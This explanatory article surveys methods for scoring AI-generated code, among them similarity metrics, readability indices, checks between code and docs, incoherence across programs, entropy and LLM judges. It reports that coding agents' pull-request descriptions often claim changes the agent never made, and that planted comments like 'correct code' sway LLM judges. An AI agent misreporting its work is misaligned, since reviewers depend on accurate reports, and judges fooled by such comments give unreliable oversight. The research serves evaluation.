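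Comparing data flow helps detect some errors. In another of the paper's examples, a function returns `x` instead of `y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, but the data flow differs. Data flow doesn't help with the altered all-pairs program, where no variable has changed. By the paper's definitions, that program gets 100 for both syntax and data flow and 94.7 for weighted tokens, so its CodeBLEU is about 97.6, which is higher than its BLEU. By contrast, a correct program that differs from its reference only in the name of a local variable has a CodeBLEU of 88.04, up from a BLEU of 75.71.

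### What similarity scores predict

In 2021, Chen and colleagues argued against BLEU by plotting the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs on four randomly chosen HumanEval problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily.

Similarity scores are also an unreliable substitute for human opinion. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) had 12 developers rate short Python snippets from 0 to 4 by how much each helped solve the problem. They checked whether six similarity measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, ranked models the way the developers did. When two models' scores differed by less than five points out of 100, none of the six could identify the better model with 95% certainty. Researchers had been claiming progress based on very small differences.

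*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) compares the meaning of tokens instead of requiring exact matches. A neural network trained on code turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, including the task description. The metric pairs each token in the candidate with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token to get recall, and combines the two into a final score. In one example, the task is to find an item's position in a list. BLEU ranks a wrong program that reports only whether the item is present above a correct program whose loop differs from the reference's, while CodeBERTScore ranks the correct program higher.

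Across many programs, the improvement was modest. Zhou and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between CodeBERTScore and passing HumanEval's tests was 0.553 for Java, 0.422 for Python, 0.327 for C++ and 0.319 for JavaScript. METEOR, an older measure borrowed from translation, did very slightly better on Java and JavaScript. CodeBERTScore had a clearer lead in predicting which Python snippets people preferred, at 0.517 compared with 0.374 for BLEU. Correlations of this size are too weak to determine whether a particular program works.

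More recently, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, generated 1,024 random C programs that each compute a checksum as they run, which makes correct behaviour easy to check. They compiled the programs and had a model from Meta translate the machine-level code back into a higher-level form. They then recompiled the translation, compared its text with the original machine-level code, and ran it to see whether the checksum matched.

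Without compiler optimisation, 33% of the programs gave the correct checksum, and with it 63% did. Among translations that compiled, the correlation between similarity and a correct checksum ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, depending on the measure and the optimisation, and was highest for CodeBLEU on optimised programs. On unoptimised programs, a version of BLEU that counts only single tokens averaged higher for the failures (0.84) than for the successes (0.81). Programs that scored above 0.9 frequently failed and programs below 0.7 often worked, though Näumann and colleagues give no counts for either. The study covers one model and artificial programs, so the exact correlations may not apply elsewhere. But the failures above 0.9 are the kind of error that the `True`-to-`False` change produces, and any measure of textual overlap can give such errors a high score.

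### Scoring readability directly

The obvious way to measure readability is to ask people to rate it. In one well-known dataset, 121 participants each rated 100 Java snippets from 1 to 5. People can't rate every program a model writes, so researchers build automatic scores and check them against human ratings.

Wang and Barr compared readability scores with ratings of 1,100 code samples from six collections. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical. GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly for a readability score, averaged 0.537, ranging from 0.206 on the 100 Java snippets to 0.759 on another collection. An older formula with three features reached 0.751 on the same Java snippets. Wang and Barr's own model, a linear formula with 11 features such as operators per line and the predictability of names, averaged 0.631.

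GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at detecting deliberate damage than at ranking ordinary programs. When Wang and Barr made Java classes less readable in 13 ways, such as scrambling names or deleting comments, it gave the damaged version a lower score 95.5% of the time. But it gave 18 out of 20 to an ordinary snippet with three dense statements, even though it listed several problems, including a one-letter name and unexplained numbers. Human raters gave that snippet an average of 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of its collection. Older formulas also make mistakes. A famous compact program for finding the day of the week stores a table of month offsets in a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, but four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability.

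Another approach is to specify a style and check whether the model follows it. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2024) introduced RACE, a benchmark for readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency. For readability, the instructions might require lines of at most 60 characters and functions of at most 20 lines, a particular naming convention, or a comment on each function. Simple rules then check the code's text and syntax tree. This avoids arguments about taste, but a program can follow every instruction and still be confusing. RACE's overall score also counts only programs that are both correct and compliant, so it can't measure fluency separately from correctness.

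For maintainability, RACE includes the Maintainability Index, a formula from the 1990s:

171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin(√(2.4 C))

V measures the volume of operators and operands, G is the number of decisions plus one, L is the number of lines, and C is the proportion of comment lines. Zheng and colleagues rescale the result to between 0 and 100. Of the 28 models they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini had the best correctness score (70.1) and the lowest index (64.4), while a version of CodeLlama had the worst correctness score (19.2) and the highest index (85.3). The formula favours short code with few decisions, and code that does too little is often short, so a two-line function that always returns False would have a higher index than the all-pairs program.

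*COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) scores correctness and quality separately. It tests three models on 50 problems from programming contests, with 64 attempts per problem. Correctness is the percentage of tests passed. Quality is measured by CodeScene, a commercial tool that analyses code without running it. CodeScene's score out of 10 is based on how complicated and deeply nested the logic is, how long functions are, whether code is duplicated, how things are named, and whether the program follows the conventions of its language. COMPASS converts this score to a scale of 100.

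The correlation between quality and correctness was 0.089 across all three models, so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. It was −0.014 for O4-Mini-High and 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.359 for Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4's correct programs tended to be better structured, though quality still accounted for only about 13% of the variation in correctness.

The data may make quality and correctness look more independent than they are. Most quality scores were between 80 and 100, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. O4-Mini-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed about 95% of the tests on average, so there were few failures for low quality to predict. Claude Opus 4 passed 72%, with a much wider spread. Its higher correlation might come more from those extra failures than from how it writes code. Pooling the models lowers the correlation further, because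 Claude Opus 4 passed the fewest tests but had better average quality than O4-Mini-High.

Results for newer models are similar. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) used a readability formula they had fitted to human ratings to score Python from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and two other models. Scores did not differ significantly between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed (p = 0.27), but only about 5% of the solutions to the main set of tested problems had failed, so the study could have missed a small difference. Overall, the models' code was about as readable as human code for the same tasks, scoring higher than the human version in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and 51% on programming puzzles.

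### The prose around the code

The explanation needs its own score because it can be well written and false. The note attached to the neighbours program, "Checks every pair", is clear and brief but false. Evtikhiev and colleagues describe an earlier study of automatic code summaries in which people rated conciseness, fluency and content adequacy separately, each on a five-point scale. On such a form, the note would score well for conciseness and fluency and badly for content, although polished style can sway judges.

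Longer explanations aren't necessarily better. Ye, Ran and colleagues had two people compare pairs of human- and AI-written programs and label what was wrong with the less readable one. The most common problems in human code were missing comments and inconsistent style. Typical problems in the models' code included needless complexity and redundant comments, which repeat what the code already makes obvious and were rare in human code.

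### Does readable code help people find bugs?

The main argument for scoring fluency as well as test results, even though fluency is a poor guide to correctness, is that people still have to read the code. Somebody will need to change it later, and maintainers reject working changes over style. Wang and Barr argue that human review is becoming the bottleneck as coding agents produce more code, though they don't measure review time. They also argue that readable code helps the agents, which can take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

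A stronger claim is that readable code makes errors easier to find. Much readability research can't test this because it relies on opinions. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) reviews studies that compare different ways of writing the same code. It found that 30 studies asked participants for their personal opinion and 15 asked them to act on the code.

The best direct evidence concerns names. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2016), in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, compared whole words, abbreviations and single letters as names. Each of 72 professional C# developers looked for defects in code with all three kinds of name, and they found the defects faster when the names were whole words (participants as described in their later paper, *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*). In *Descriptive Compound Identifier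 Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found a semantic error about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names. The advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error, which doesn't require understanding what the code does. This is consistent with the names helping by making the code easier to understand.

Scanniello and colleagues (2017), however, found that participants fixed faults with the same effort and success whether names were abbreviated or full words. This may be because fixing a fault is a different task from finding one, or because good abbreviations carry enough meaning. In an older experiment described in the paper on descriptive names, participants understood code better when names were abbreviations or full words than when they were single letters.

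Good names therefore probably help people find some bugs modestly faster. This is much weaker than showing that a program with a higher readability score is safer to review. The two naming experiments that found a benefit used short pieces of code and measured speed, and their participants knew there was an error to find. Someone reviewing a model's code doesn't know whether there is an error, and tidy code might lead them to look less carefully. The neighbours program already has descriptive names, which make it easy to see that it compares only adjacent numbers, but only for a reader who asks whether that is enough.

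## Coherence within an answer and between answers

Someone without reliable tests or an expert reviewer can still look for contradictions. Within an answer, the code should match its comments, tests, explanation and docstring (the description at the top of a function). Across answers, programs that a model writes separately for the same task should give the same output on the same input. A contradiction of either kind usually means there is a mistake somewhere, but agreement doesn't show that a program is correct.

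### Agreement inside one answer

An accurate note would make the neighbours answer coherent, but the program would still be wrong. The same is true of an accurate docstring and a test that the program passes, such as one on a sorted list.

A correct program can also have a false comment. *CodeCrash* (2025) studies how models read code, partly by adding misleading comments to working functions. One of these functions collects the items of three inputs as the keys of a dictionary. According to the added comments, the collecting step does nothing and the function always returns an empty dictionary. The code still works, so it would pass its tests. GPT-4o traced the function step by step and reached the right output, then dropped it in favour of the false comment.

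Comments can also affect the code a model writes, because it generates both as one text. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that the commenting habits of 88 models didn't correlate with their pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The researchers then gave weaker models comments from a stronger source. Comments describing a correct solution raised pass@1 by 17.2% on average, similar-looking comments describing a wrong solution made no difference, and coherent comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested comments generated from buggy code, which describe the bug as if it were intended. Models trained to repair bugs did no better with these comments, and sometimes slightly worse.

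### Checking code against its description

Documentation can describe something the code doesn't do, contradict the code, or leave out something the code does. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from pandas, a data-analysis library. According to the docstring, a function records every successful use of a certain calculation method, but the function only switches a test mode on or off and clears the record. In another project, the documented return value is the highest index plus one, but the code returns the index without adding one. Someone who sees only that function can't tell whether the code or the documentation is wrong.

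Documentation is meant to be shorter than code, so omissions are mostly harmless, but language models often flag them. Xu and colleagues collected 1,991 functions with their documentation from 20 open-source projects. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of the functions as inconsistent, depending on the dataset. DocPrism has a model categorize each mismatch, then filters out the omissions. It flagged 17% of the functions, and 63% of those flags were right. By this count, at least 11% of the functions, all written by human developers, had a real error in either the code or the documentation.

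Coding agents also describe their own changes when they submit a pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 such descriptions by simple signs, such as whether an agent that mentions tests has changed any test files. They flagged 406 requests (1.7%) as strongly inconsistent. The true share is uncertain, because on 600 hand-labelled requests the score found only 55% of the real mismatches and 26% of its flags were wrong. Among 432 mismatches that people classified, the most common kind (45.4%) was a description of changes the agent hadn't made.

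Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The descriptions may not be the reason for this difference. Placeholder or boilerplate text made up 18.8% of the classified mismatches, so some of the rejected requests may have been unfinished.

Evaluators can replace some of this reading with a round-trip test. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024), a model describes a program and then writes a new program from the description alone. The evaluator checks whether the two programs behave the same way, for instance with unit tests. A false or vague description will often lead to a program that behaves differently. But the neighbours program would pass, because an accurate description of it leads to another program that compares neighbours.

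Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, add a formal specification. An answer now has three parts: code, docstring and annotations, which are the precondition and postcondition. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the annotations require a non-empty list and a result that is in the list and at least as large as everything else in it. Clover accepts an answer only if it passes six checks:

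- Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations.
- GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and it gives the same outputs as the original on five inputs.
- GPT-4 writes new code from the docstring alone, and it passes the same comparison.
- GPT-4 writes new annotations from the docstring, and Dafny proves them equivalent to the originals.
- GPT-4 writes a new docstring from the code, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges that it means the same as the original.
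- GPT-4 writes a new docstring from the annotations, and it passes the same judgement.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs they had written and checked by hand. Clover accepted 45 of them when each check had one attempt, and 52 when each had ten. They also made four faulty versions of every program, changing one or two of the three parts. All 240 still passed Dafny's proof, but none passed all six checks. In one group, the code and annotations matched each other but not the docstring, as in the neighbours example, where the program provably meets a one-sided specification. Rebuilding the annotations from the docstring exposed all 60 programs in this group.

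The experiment left out answers in which all three parts are wrong in the same way. The neighbours program would probably pass every check if its docstring and annotations also described comparing neighbours. Agreement with the docstring is therefore evidence of correctness if the docstring is the user's own request, but if the model wrote it, agreement shows only that the model described its own program accurately.

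### Incoherence as a lower bound on error

Comparing programs with each other doesn't require a description. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between programs to set a lower limit on how often the programs are wrong.

Let f be the correct function for a task, and let X be an input drawn at random from those the program is likely to meet. P, P₁ and P₂ are programs that the model generates independently for the task. The pointwise error E and the incoherence I are two probabilities:

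E = Pr(P(X) ≠ f(X))

I = Pr(P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X))

Estimating E requires the right answers, but estimating I only requires running the programs. The theorem is that I ≤ 2E. Whenever P₁(X) and P₂(X) differ, at least one of them is not f(X), so I is at most the probability that at least one program is wrong on X. That probability is at most the sum of the two programs' error probabilities, which is E + E = 2E.

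Suppose that on some input a model's programs give the right output with probability 0.7 and two different wrong outputs with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Two programs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so the probability that they disagree is I = 0.46. From this value alone, we can conclude that the error probability E is at least 0.23, while its true value is 0.30.

The bound is low partly because it counts twice the cases where both programs are wrong. Independence gives a slightly better bound. Both programs are right with probability at least (1 − E)², and they agree whenever both are right, so I ≤ 1 − (1 − E)². With I = 0.46, E is at least 0.265. The remaining gap comes from wrong programs that agree with each other.

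If instead the output with probability 0.7 is wrong and the one with probability 0.1 is right, I is still 0.46 but E is 0.90. If every program has the same bug and gives the same wrong output, I = 0 and E = 1. A high I therefore shows that errors are common, but a low I doesn't show that they are rare.

A run of agreements puts an upper limit on I. If I were above 1%, the chance that 299 independent comparisons all agreed would be less than 5%. Each of those comparisons needs two new programs, which takes a lot of computation, so Valentin and colleagues instead generate a fixed set of programs per task, usually ten, and compare those on many inputs. Their estimate therefore describes that set and only approximates the model's full range of programs.

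### The test on sixteen models

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises. They ran each task's ten programs on 1,000 inputs, made by mutating the benchmark's own. They counted a task as faulty if any sampled output differed from the reference solution's, and as detected if any two compared programs disagreed. On average, disagreement detected 69% of the faulty tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval.

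Ranking the models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@1. The Spearman correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. This supports using incoherence to compare models without reference solutions, but a model that always repeated the same mistakes would rank far too high.

The averages also hide large differences in detection. A longer version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives the results for each model. These are five of them on HumanEval:

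| Model | Mean error | Mean incoherence | Faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% |

The two Claude models made the fewest errors but tended to repeat them, so most of their faulty tasks went undetected. For Claude 4 Opus, the theorem guarantees only that the average error is at least about 0.3%, while the measured error was 6.3%. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate and its errors were much easier to detect, so an accurate model doesn't necessarily have a low detection rate.

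More varied programs make errors easier to find. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Generating 50 programs per task instead of ten increased detection from 72% to 81%, but raised the cost from about $9 to $44. With only two programs per task, detection was 40%.

Complete agreement among the programs was only weak evidence that they were correct. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was 19%, compared with 30% over all MBPP tasks. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 5% and 11%.

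### Tasks with several right outputs

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives (reports of an error when there is none). This follows from the theorem, but the theorem assumes that every input has exactly one right output. Suppose the close-pairs task asked for any close pair instead of True or False. For [1.0, 1.1, 5.0, 5.1] and a threshold of 0.5, one program could return 1.0 and 1.1 and another 5.0 and 5.1. Both would be right, so E would be 0, but I would be above 0 because the programs disagree.

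Inputs that the specification doesn't cover can cause the same problem. Two correct programs for finding the largest number may treat an empty list differently, and automatic mutation can produce an empty list unless a precondition excludes it.

The experiment couldn't have exposed such false alarms, because it treated the reference solution as the only right answer. When two programs disagreed, at least one had to differ from the reference, so it counted as wrong. The MBPP results suggest this may matter. Claude 4 Opus had an error of 27% on MBPP but an incoherence of only 6%, so its programs agreed with each other much more often than with the reference. The programs may have shared bugs, or some references may depend on choices that the task descriptions don't mention.

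Many tasks in BigCodeBench allow a range of outputs, so comparing exact outputs can penalise harmless differences. For this benchmark, *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) instead groups programs by which of the specification's requirements they meet. This method requires someone to turn the description into requirements that a computer can check.

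### Graded distances

He and colleagues also measure how much programs disagree. They put programs that behave identically on ten generated inputs into one group. The distance between two groups is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, with a reduced penalty if both crash. They then calculate two scores:

- SDE (semantic distance entropy) multiplies the distance between each pair of groups by both groups' shares of the programs, and adds up the results.
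- DSDE (dominant semantic distance entropy) uses only distances from the group containing the first program, because that is the program the user would receive. It multiplies each distance by the other group's share and adds up the results.

Suppose ten programs form groups of seven, two and one, and the groups differ from each other on every input. SDE is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23. DSDE is 0.3 if the first program belongs to the largest group and 0.9 if it is in a group by itself. If the group of two differed from the largest group on only one input in ten, DSDE for a first program in the largest group would fall from 0.3 to 0.12.

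To measure how well each score separates correct programs from wrong ones, He and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models on LiveCodeBench, DSDE scored 0.81 to 0.84 and SDE scored 0.79 to 0.83. In their tests, the measure from Valentin and colleagues scored only 0.53 to 0.69.

Graded distances probably don't explain that gap, which more likely comes from how He and colleagues ran the older measure, incoherence, or from the treatment of crashes. Incoherence is already graded, since it counts a disagreement on one input in ten as a tenth of a disagreement. By definition, SDE is exactly half of incoherence whenever no program crashes, as the example's values of 0.23 and 0.46 show, so the two measures should then rank tasks identically. He and colleagues classify incoherence as all-or-nothing, which fits its use for detecting faulty tasks but not the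 definition of I.

The results are still good evidence that disagreement is useful on harder tasks. Although Claude Opus 4.5 solved 83% of the LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt, DSDE reached an AUROC of 0.83 on its programs. With GPT-4o-mini, DSDE reached 0.78 using only three programs and three inputs per task, and 0.84 using ten of each. On BigCodeBench, DSDE reached only 0.67.

### Bugs that every program shares

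Another way to measure disagreement is semantic entropy, which researchers first developed for answers in ordinary language. For code, it groups programs by behaviour and computes −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the programs. Groups with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 1.16 bits, and a single group gives 0. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) found that programs were less likely to be correct when an entropy of this kind was high. Generating many programs is slow, but faster predictions of semantic entropy from a single pass through the model correlated only weakly with correctness in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026).

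A simpler measure is the share of programs in the largest group, 0.7 in this example. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) withheld answers when this share was too low. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the error rate among the remaining answers from roughly 65% to under 2%. Manual checks traced the remaining errors to task descriptions that the model had misread in the same way in most of its programs.

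*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a shared mistake. The task is to take numbers from the end of a list until every number from 1 to k has appeared, and to count the steps. Three programs from the small model Qwen3-8B go through the list in different ways, but all three count only the numbers between 1 and k. For the list [1, 7, 2] and k = 2, the right answer is 3, but all three would return 2. Their semantic entropy is 0.

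To see how often this happens, Wei and colleagues generated six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared one wrong behaviour in 49% of these problems with Qwen3-8B and in 31% with GLM4-9B, another small model. When three of the six programs came from each model, the figure dropped to 6%.

Their remedy is to average the group shares across models before computing the entropy. If all of one model's programs behave one way and all of another's behave a different way, each model has an entropy of 0, but the combined entropy is 1 bit. In general, the combined entropy is the models' average entropy plus a term for how much the models differ.

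Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation between entropy and correctness from −0.67 to −0.74. When Wei and colleagues set the threshold to keep 5% of wrong answers, filtering by Qwen3-8B's entropy alone kept 40% of correct answers, and filtering by the combined entropy kept 72%. Pairing models from the same family helped less, and gpt-oss-120B gained nothing from the smaller model in its family. Adding a second model also changes which programs are judged, so some of these gains may come from the new programs rather than from a better measure.

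Different models can also share bugs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems and found that they failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

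Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote versions of the same missile-launch program, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. They had coding agents write the programs instead, using various models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

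These voting results probably understate what disagreement can detect, because a vote succeeds only if most of the programs are right, while a warning needs just one program to differ. But Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, where a program from another model can easily go wrong too.

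## Scoring correctness, coherence and fluency separately

Tests and comparisons between programs don't catch everything, so people and language models still read code and score it. A reader of the neighbours program sees sensible names, a short loop and perhaps an accurate note, and these can raise the score it gets for correctness. Evaluators try to prevent this with a rubric, a written guide for scoring each quality separately.

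### Building the rubric

A rubric for a program with a short note could have separate questions about correctness, coherence and fluency. A combined question such as "Is the solution clear and correct?" wouldn't work, because a program that is only one of the two has no right score.

Raters also need anchors, which are descriptions of what particular scores mean. Without them, one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Here is a possible set for a scale from 0 to 5, with 2 and 4 for cases in between:

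| Score | Correctness | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Passes every test | Every statement about the code is true | Easy to follow on a first reading |
| 3 | not used | The main description is true, but a detail is false | Some names or steps take effort to work out |
| 1 | not used | The main description is false | The reader has to trace it line by line |
| 0 | Fails at least one test | The note describes a program for another task | Its purpose stays unclear even after tracing |

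The evaluator scores correctness as pass or fail by running the tests, so no rater has to judge it. If there are no tests, an expert or an LLM judge has to score it, and the score sheet should record which one did, because they make different mistakes.

With the note "Checks each number against the next", the neighbours program gets 0 for correctness, 5 for coherence and 5 for fluency. With the note "Checks every pair", coherence drops to 1 and the other scores stay the same.

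Raters should see only what they need to answer their question. In *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, a study of chatbot replies, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) distinguish qualities that a rater can judge from the reply alone, such as fluency, from those that require other information, such as coherence with the earlier conversation. For code, the fluency rater needs the program and its note, and the coherence rater needs both to compare them. Neither needs the test result, and a rater who knows that a program failed may start to find its variable names confusing.

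The model's name and its stated confidence can influence raters in the same way. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, hides the model's identity from its LLM judge. Hiding information has limits because a careful fluency rater may still notice a bug.

Several people should score each item, since they will disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes three collections of human ratings from software research, with three to nine raters per item.

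### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression, or one striking quality, influences the scores for other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of soldiers on unrelated traits were suspiciously similar. Because of this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges consider one criterion at a time.

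Similar scores for different qualities don't prove a halo effect, because good work is often good in several ways. COMPASS found that Claude Opus 4's correct programs tended to be better structured, so a rater who gave them high scores for both correctness and structure might be right.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using student essays instead of code. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five qualities. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's strictness, then measured how strongly the leftover scores correlated. When six cheaper judges scored each quality in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

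Human raters also show a halo effect. When people and models scored the same traits in English essays, one of the two trained human raters showed at least as much of it as any model. But the figures depend on the method, since the same human raters had correlations of 0 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

Scoring everything in one call causes other problems too. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared scoring each criterion in its own call with scoring the whole list in one call. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria, individual verdicts from the open model Qwen3-32B matched about 89% of the time, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. On general tasks with three criteria, all three scores matched 41% of the time. Repeating an identical call gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time,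 so the other criteria were changing the results. Separate calls cost more but are the safer default.

### Language models as judges of code

An LLM judge needs only the task and the program, so it can score code that has no tests. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods from 2024. ICE-Score has a model score several qualities of the code separately. CodeJudge focuses on correctness and prompts the model to think slowly before it decides.

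Moon and colleagues' prompt follows CodeJudge's approach. The model reads the task, works out what the program should do, analyses the code, and reasons through its logic, possibly by simulating parts of it. It then writes a short explanation and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

A judge meant to score only correctness can still apply other standards. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) notes that CodeJudge's creators traced some of its mistakes to the model penalizing code for lacking error handling that the task didn't need. Code without that error handling may be less robust than a reviewer would like, but it still meets its specification.

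Judges don't always follow a rubric's descriptions of its score levels. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels while keeping their descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original numbering. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same scores as before, apart from random variation, but the change affected every judge tested to some degree.

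Judges also differ in strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). For code, *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that judges ranked programs fairly well but scored them too low. A fluency score of 3 from one judge therefore can't be compared with a 3 from another until both have scored the same human-rated examples.

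### Six edits that leave the behaviour unchanged

Moon and colleagues tested whether a program's appearance affects judgements of its correctness. They chose 200 beginner programming-contest problems for each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by people, for 2,000 programs in all. After removing all the original comments, they made six versions of each program, none of which behaved differently from the original:

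- A comment reading "correct code".
- A comment claiming that an expert wrote the program.
- A comment claiming that a beginner wrote it.
- Two or three comments that describe the program falsely.
- Random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names.
- An extra function that the program never uses.

Six models judged every version. These are GPT-4o's results for C++:

| Version | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs detected |
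|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.5% | 58.4% |
| "Correct code" | 94.8% | 49.0% |
| Expert author | 91.0% | 57.6% |
| Beginner author | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| False description | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Random names | 89.1% | 52.8% |
| Unused function | 86.5% | 59.2% |

The "correct code" comment made GPT-4o more likely to accept every kind of program. The share of wrong programs it accepted rose from 41.6% to 51.0%, but it also accepted more correct programs, so its overall accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 71.9%. If half of a model's programs were correct, this judge would put the pass rate at about 66% without the comment and 73% with it.

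The same comment made all six judges miss more wrong programs in all five languages, lowering detection by 6.9 to 31.1 points. False descriptions usually made judges reject more working code instead. For Java, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. A false comment should lower the coherence score, but these judges were scoring only correctness.

Random names make code harder for people to read, yet they made the judges more favourable in 80% of cases. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, even two-letter random names had this effect, and longer names had a stronger one. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but with eight, Gemini accepted 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and detected only 46.7% of wrong ones, down from 63.5%. These judges may have been treating length or apparent sophistication as a sign of quality, so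 an instruction to ignore polish wouldn't have covered the problem.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write at least three test cases from the task description, then use them to reason about the Python programs. The "correct code" comment now reduced detection of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but it increased acceptance of correct ones almost as much as before (8.1 points instead of 8.4). Accuracy on the unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

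Gemini predicted the results of these tests without running them. Running them would be a different remedy, because a comment can't change what a program returns. If the code can't be run, an evaluator can at least remove comments before a judge scores correctness. This makes four of the six edits harmless, though it doesn't help with odd names or padding.

### What current judges do

The models that Moon and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better at detecting wrong code. In November 2026, Farrag had six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, review short Python and Java programs. When prompted only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs. The comparison with GPT-4o is rough, since most of Farrag's programs came from familiar benchmarks, with known bugs, while Moon and colleagues used failed contest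 entries.

The more common error was rejecting good code. The six models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, with individual rates from 1.9% to 24.8%. However, many of the rejected programs were faulty. Farrag checked disputed programs against the written requirements and found defects in 79 that had passed an earlier audit. With corrected labels, the rate of false rejections was 3.7%. Also asking for an explanation and a fix in the prompt raised it to 5.9%.

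Farrag didn't add misleading comments or rename variables, so the low error rates don't show that the bias has disappeared. They do suggest that it has less effect on short programs, where the judge can usually work out the answer itself.

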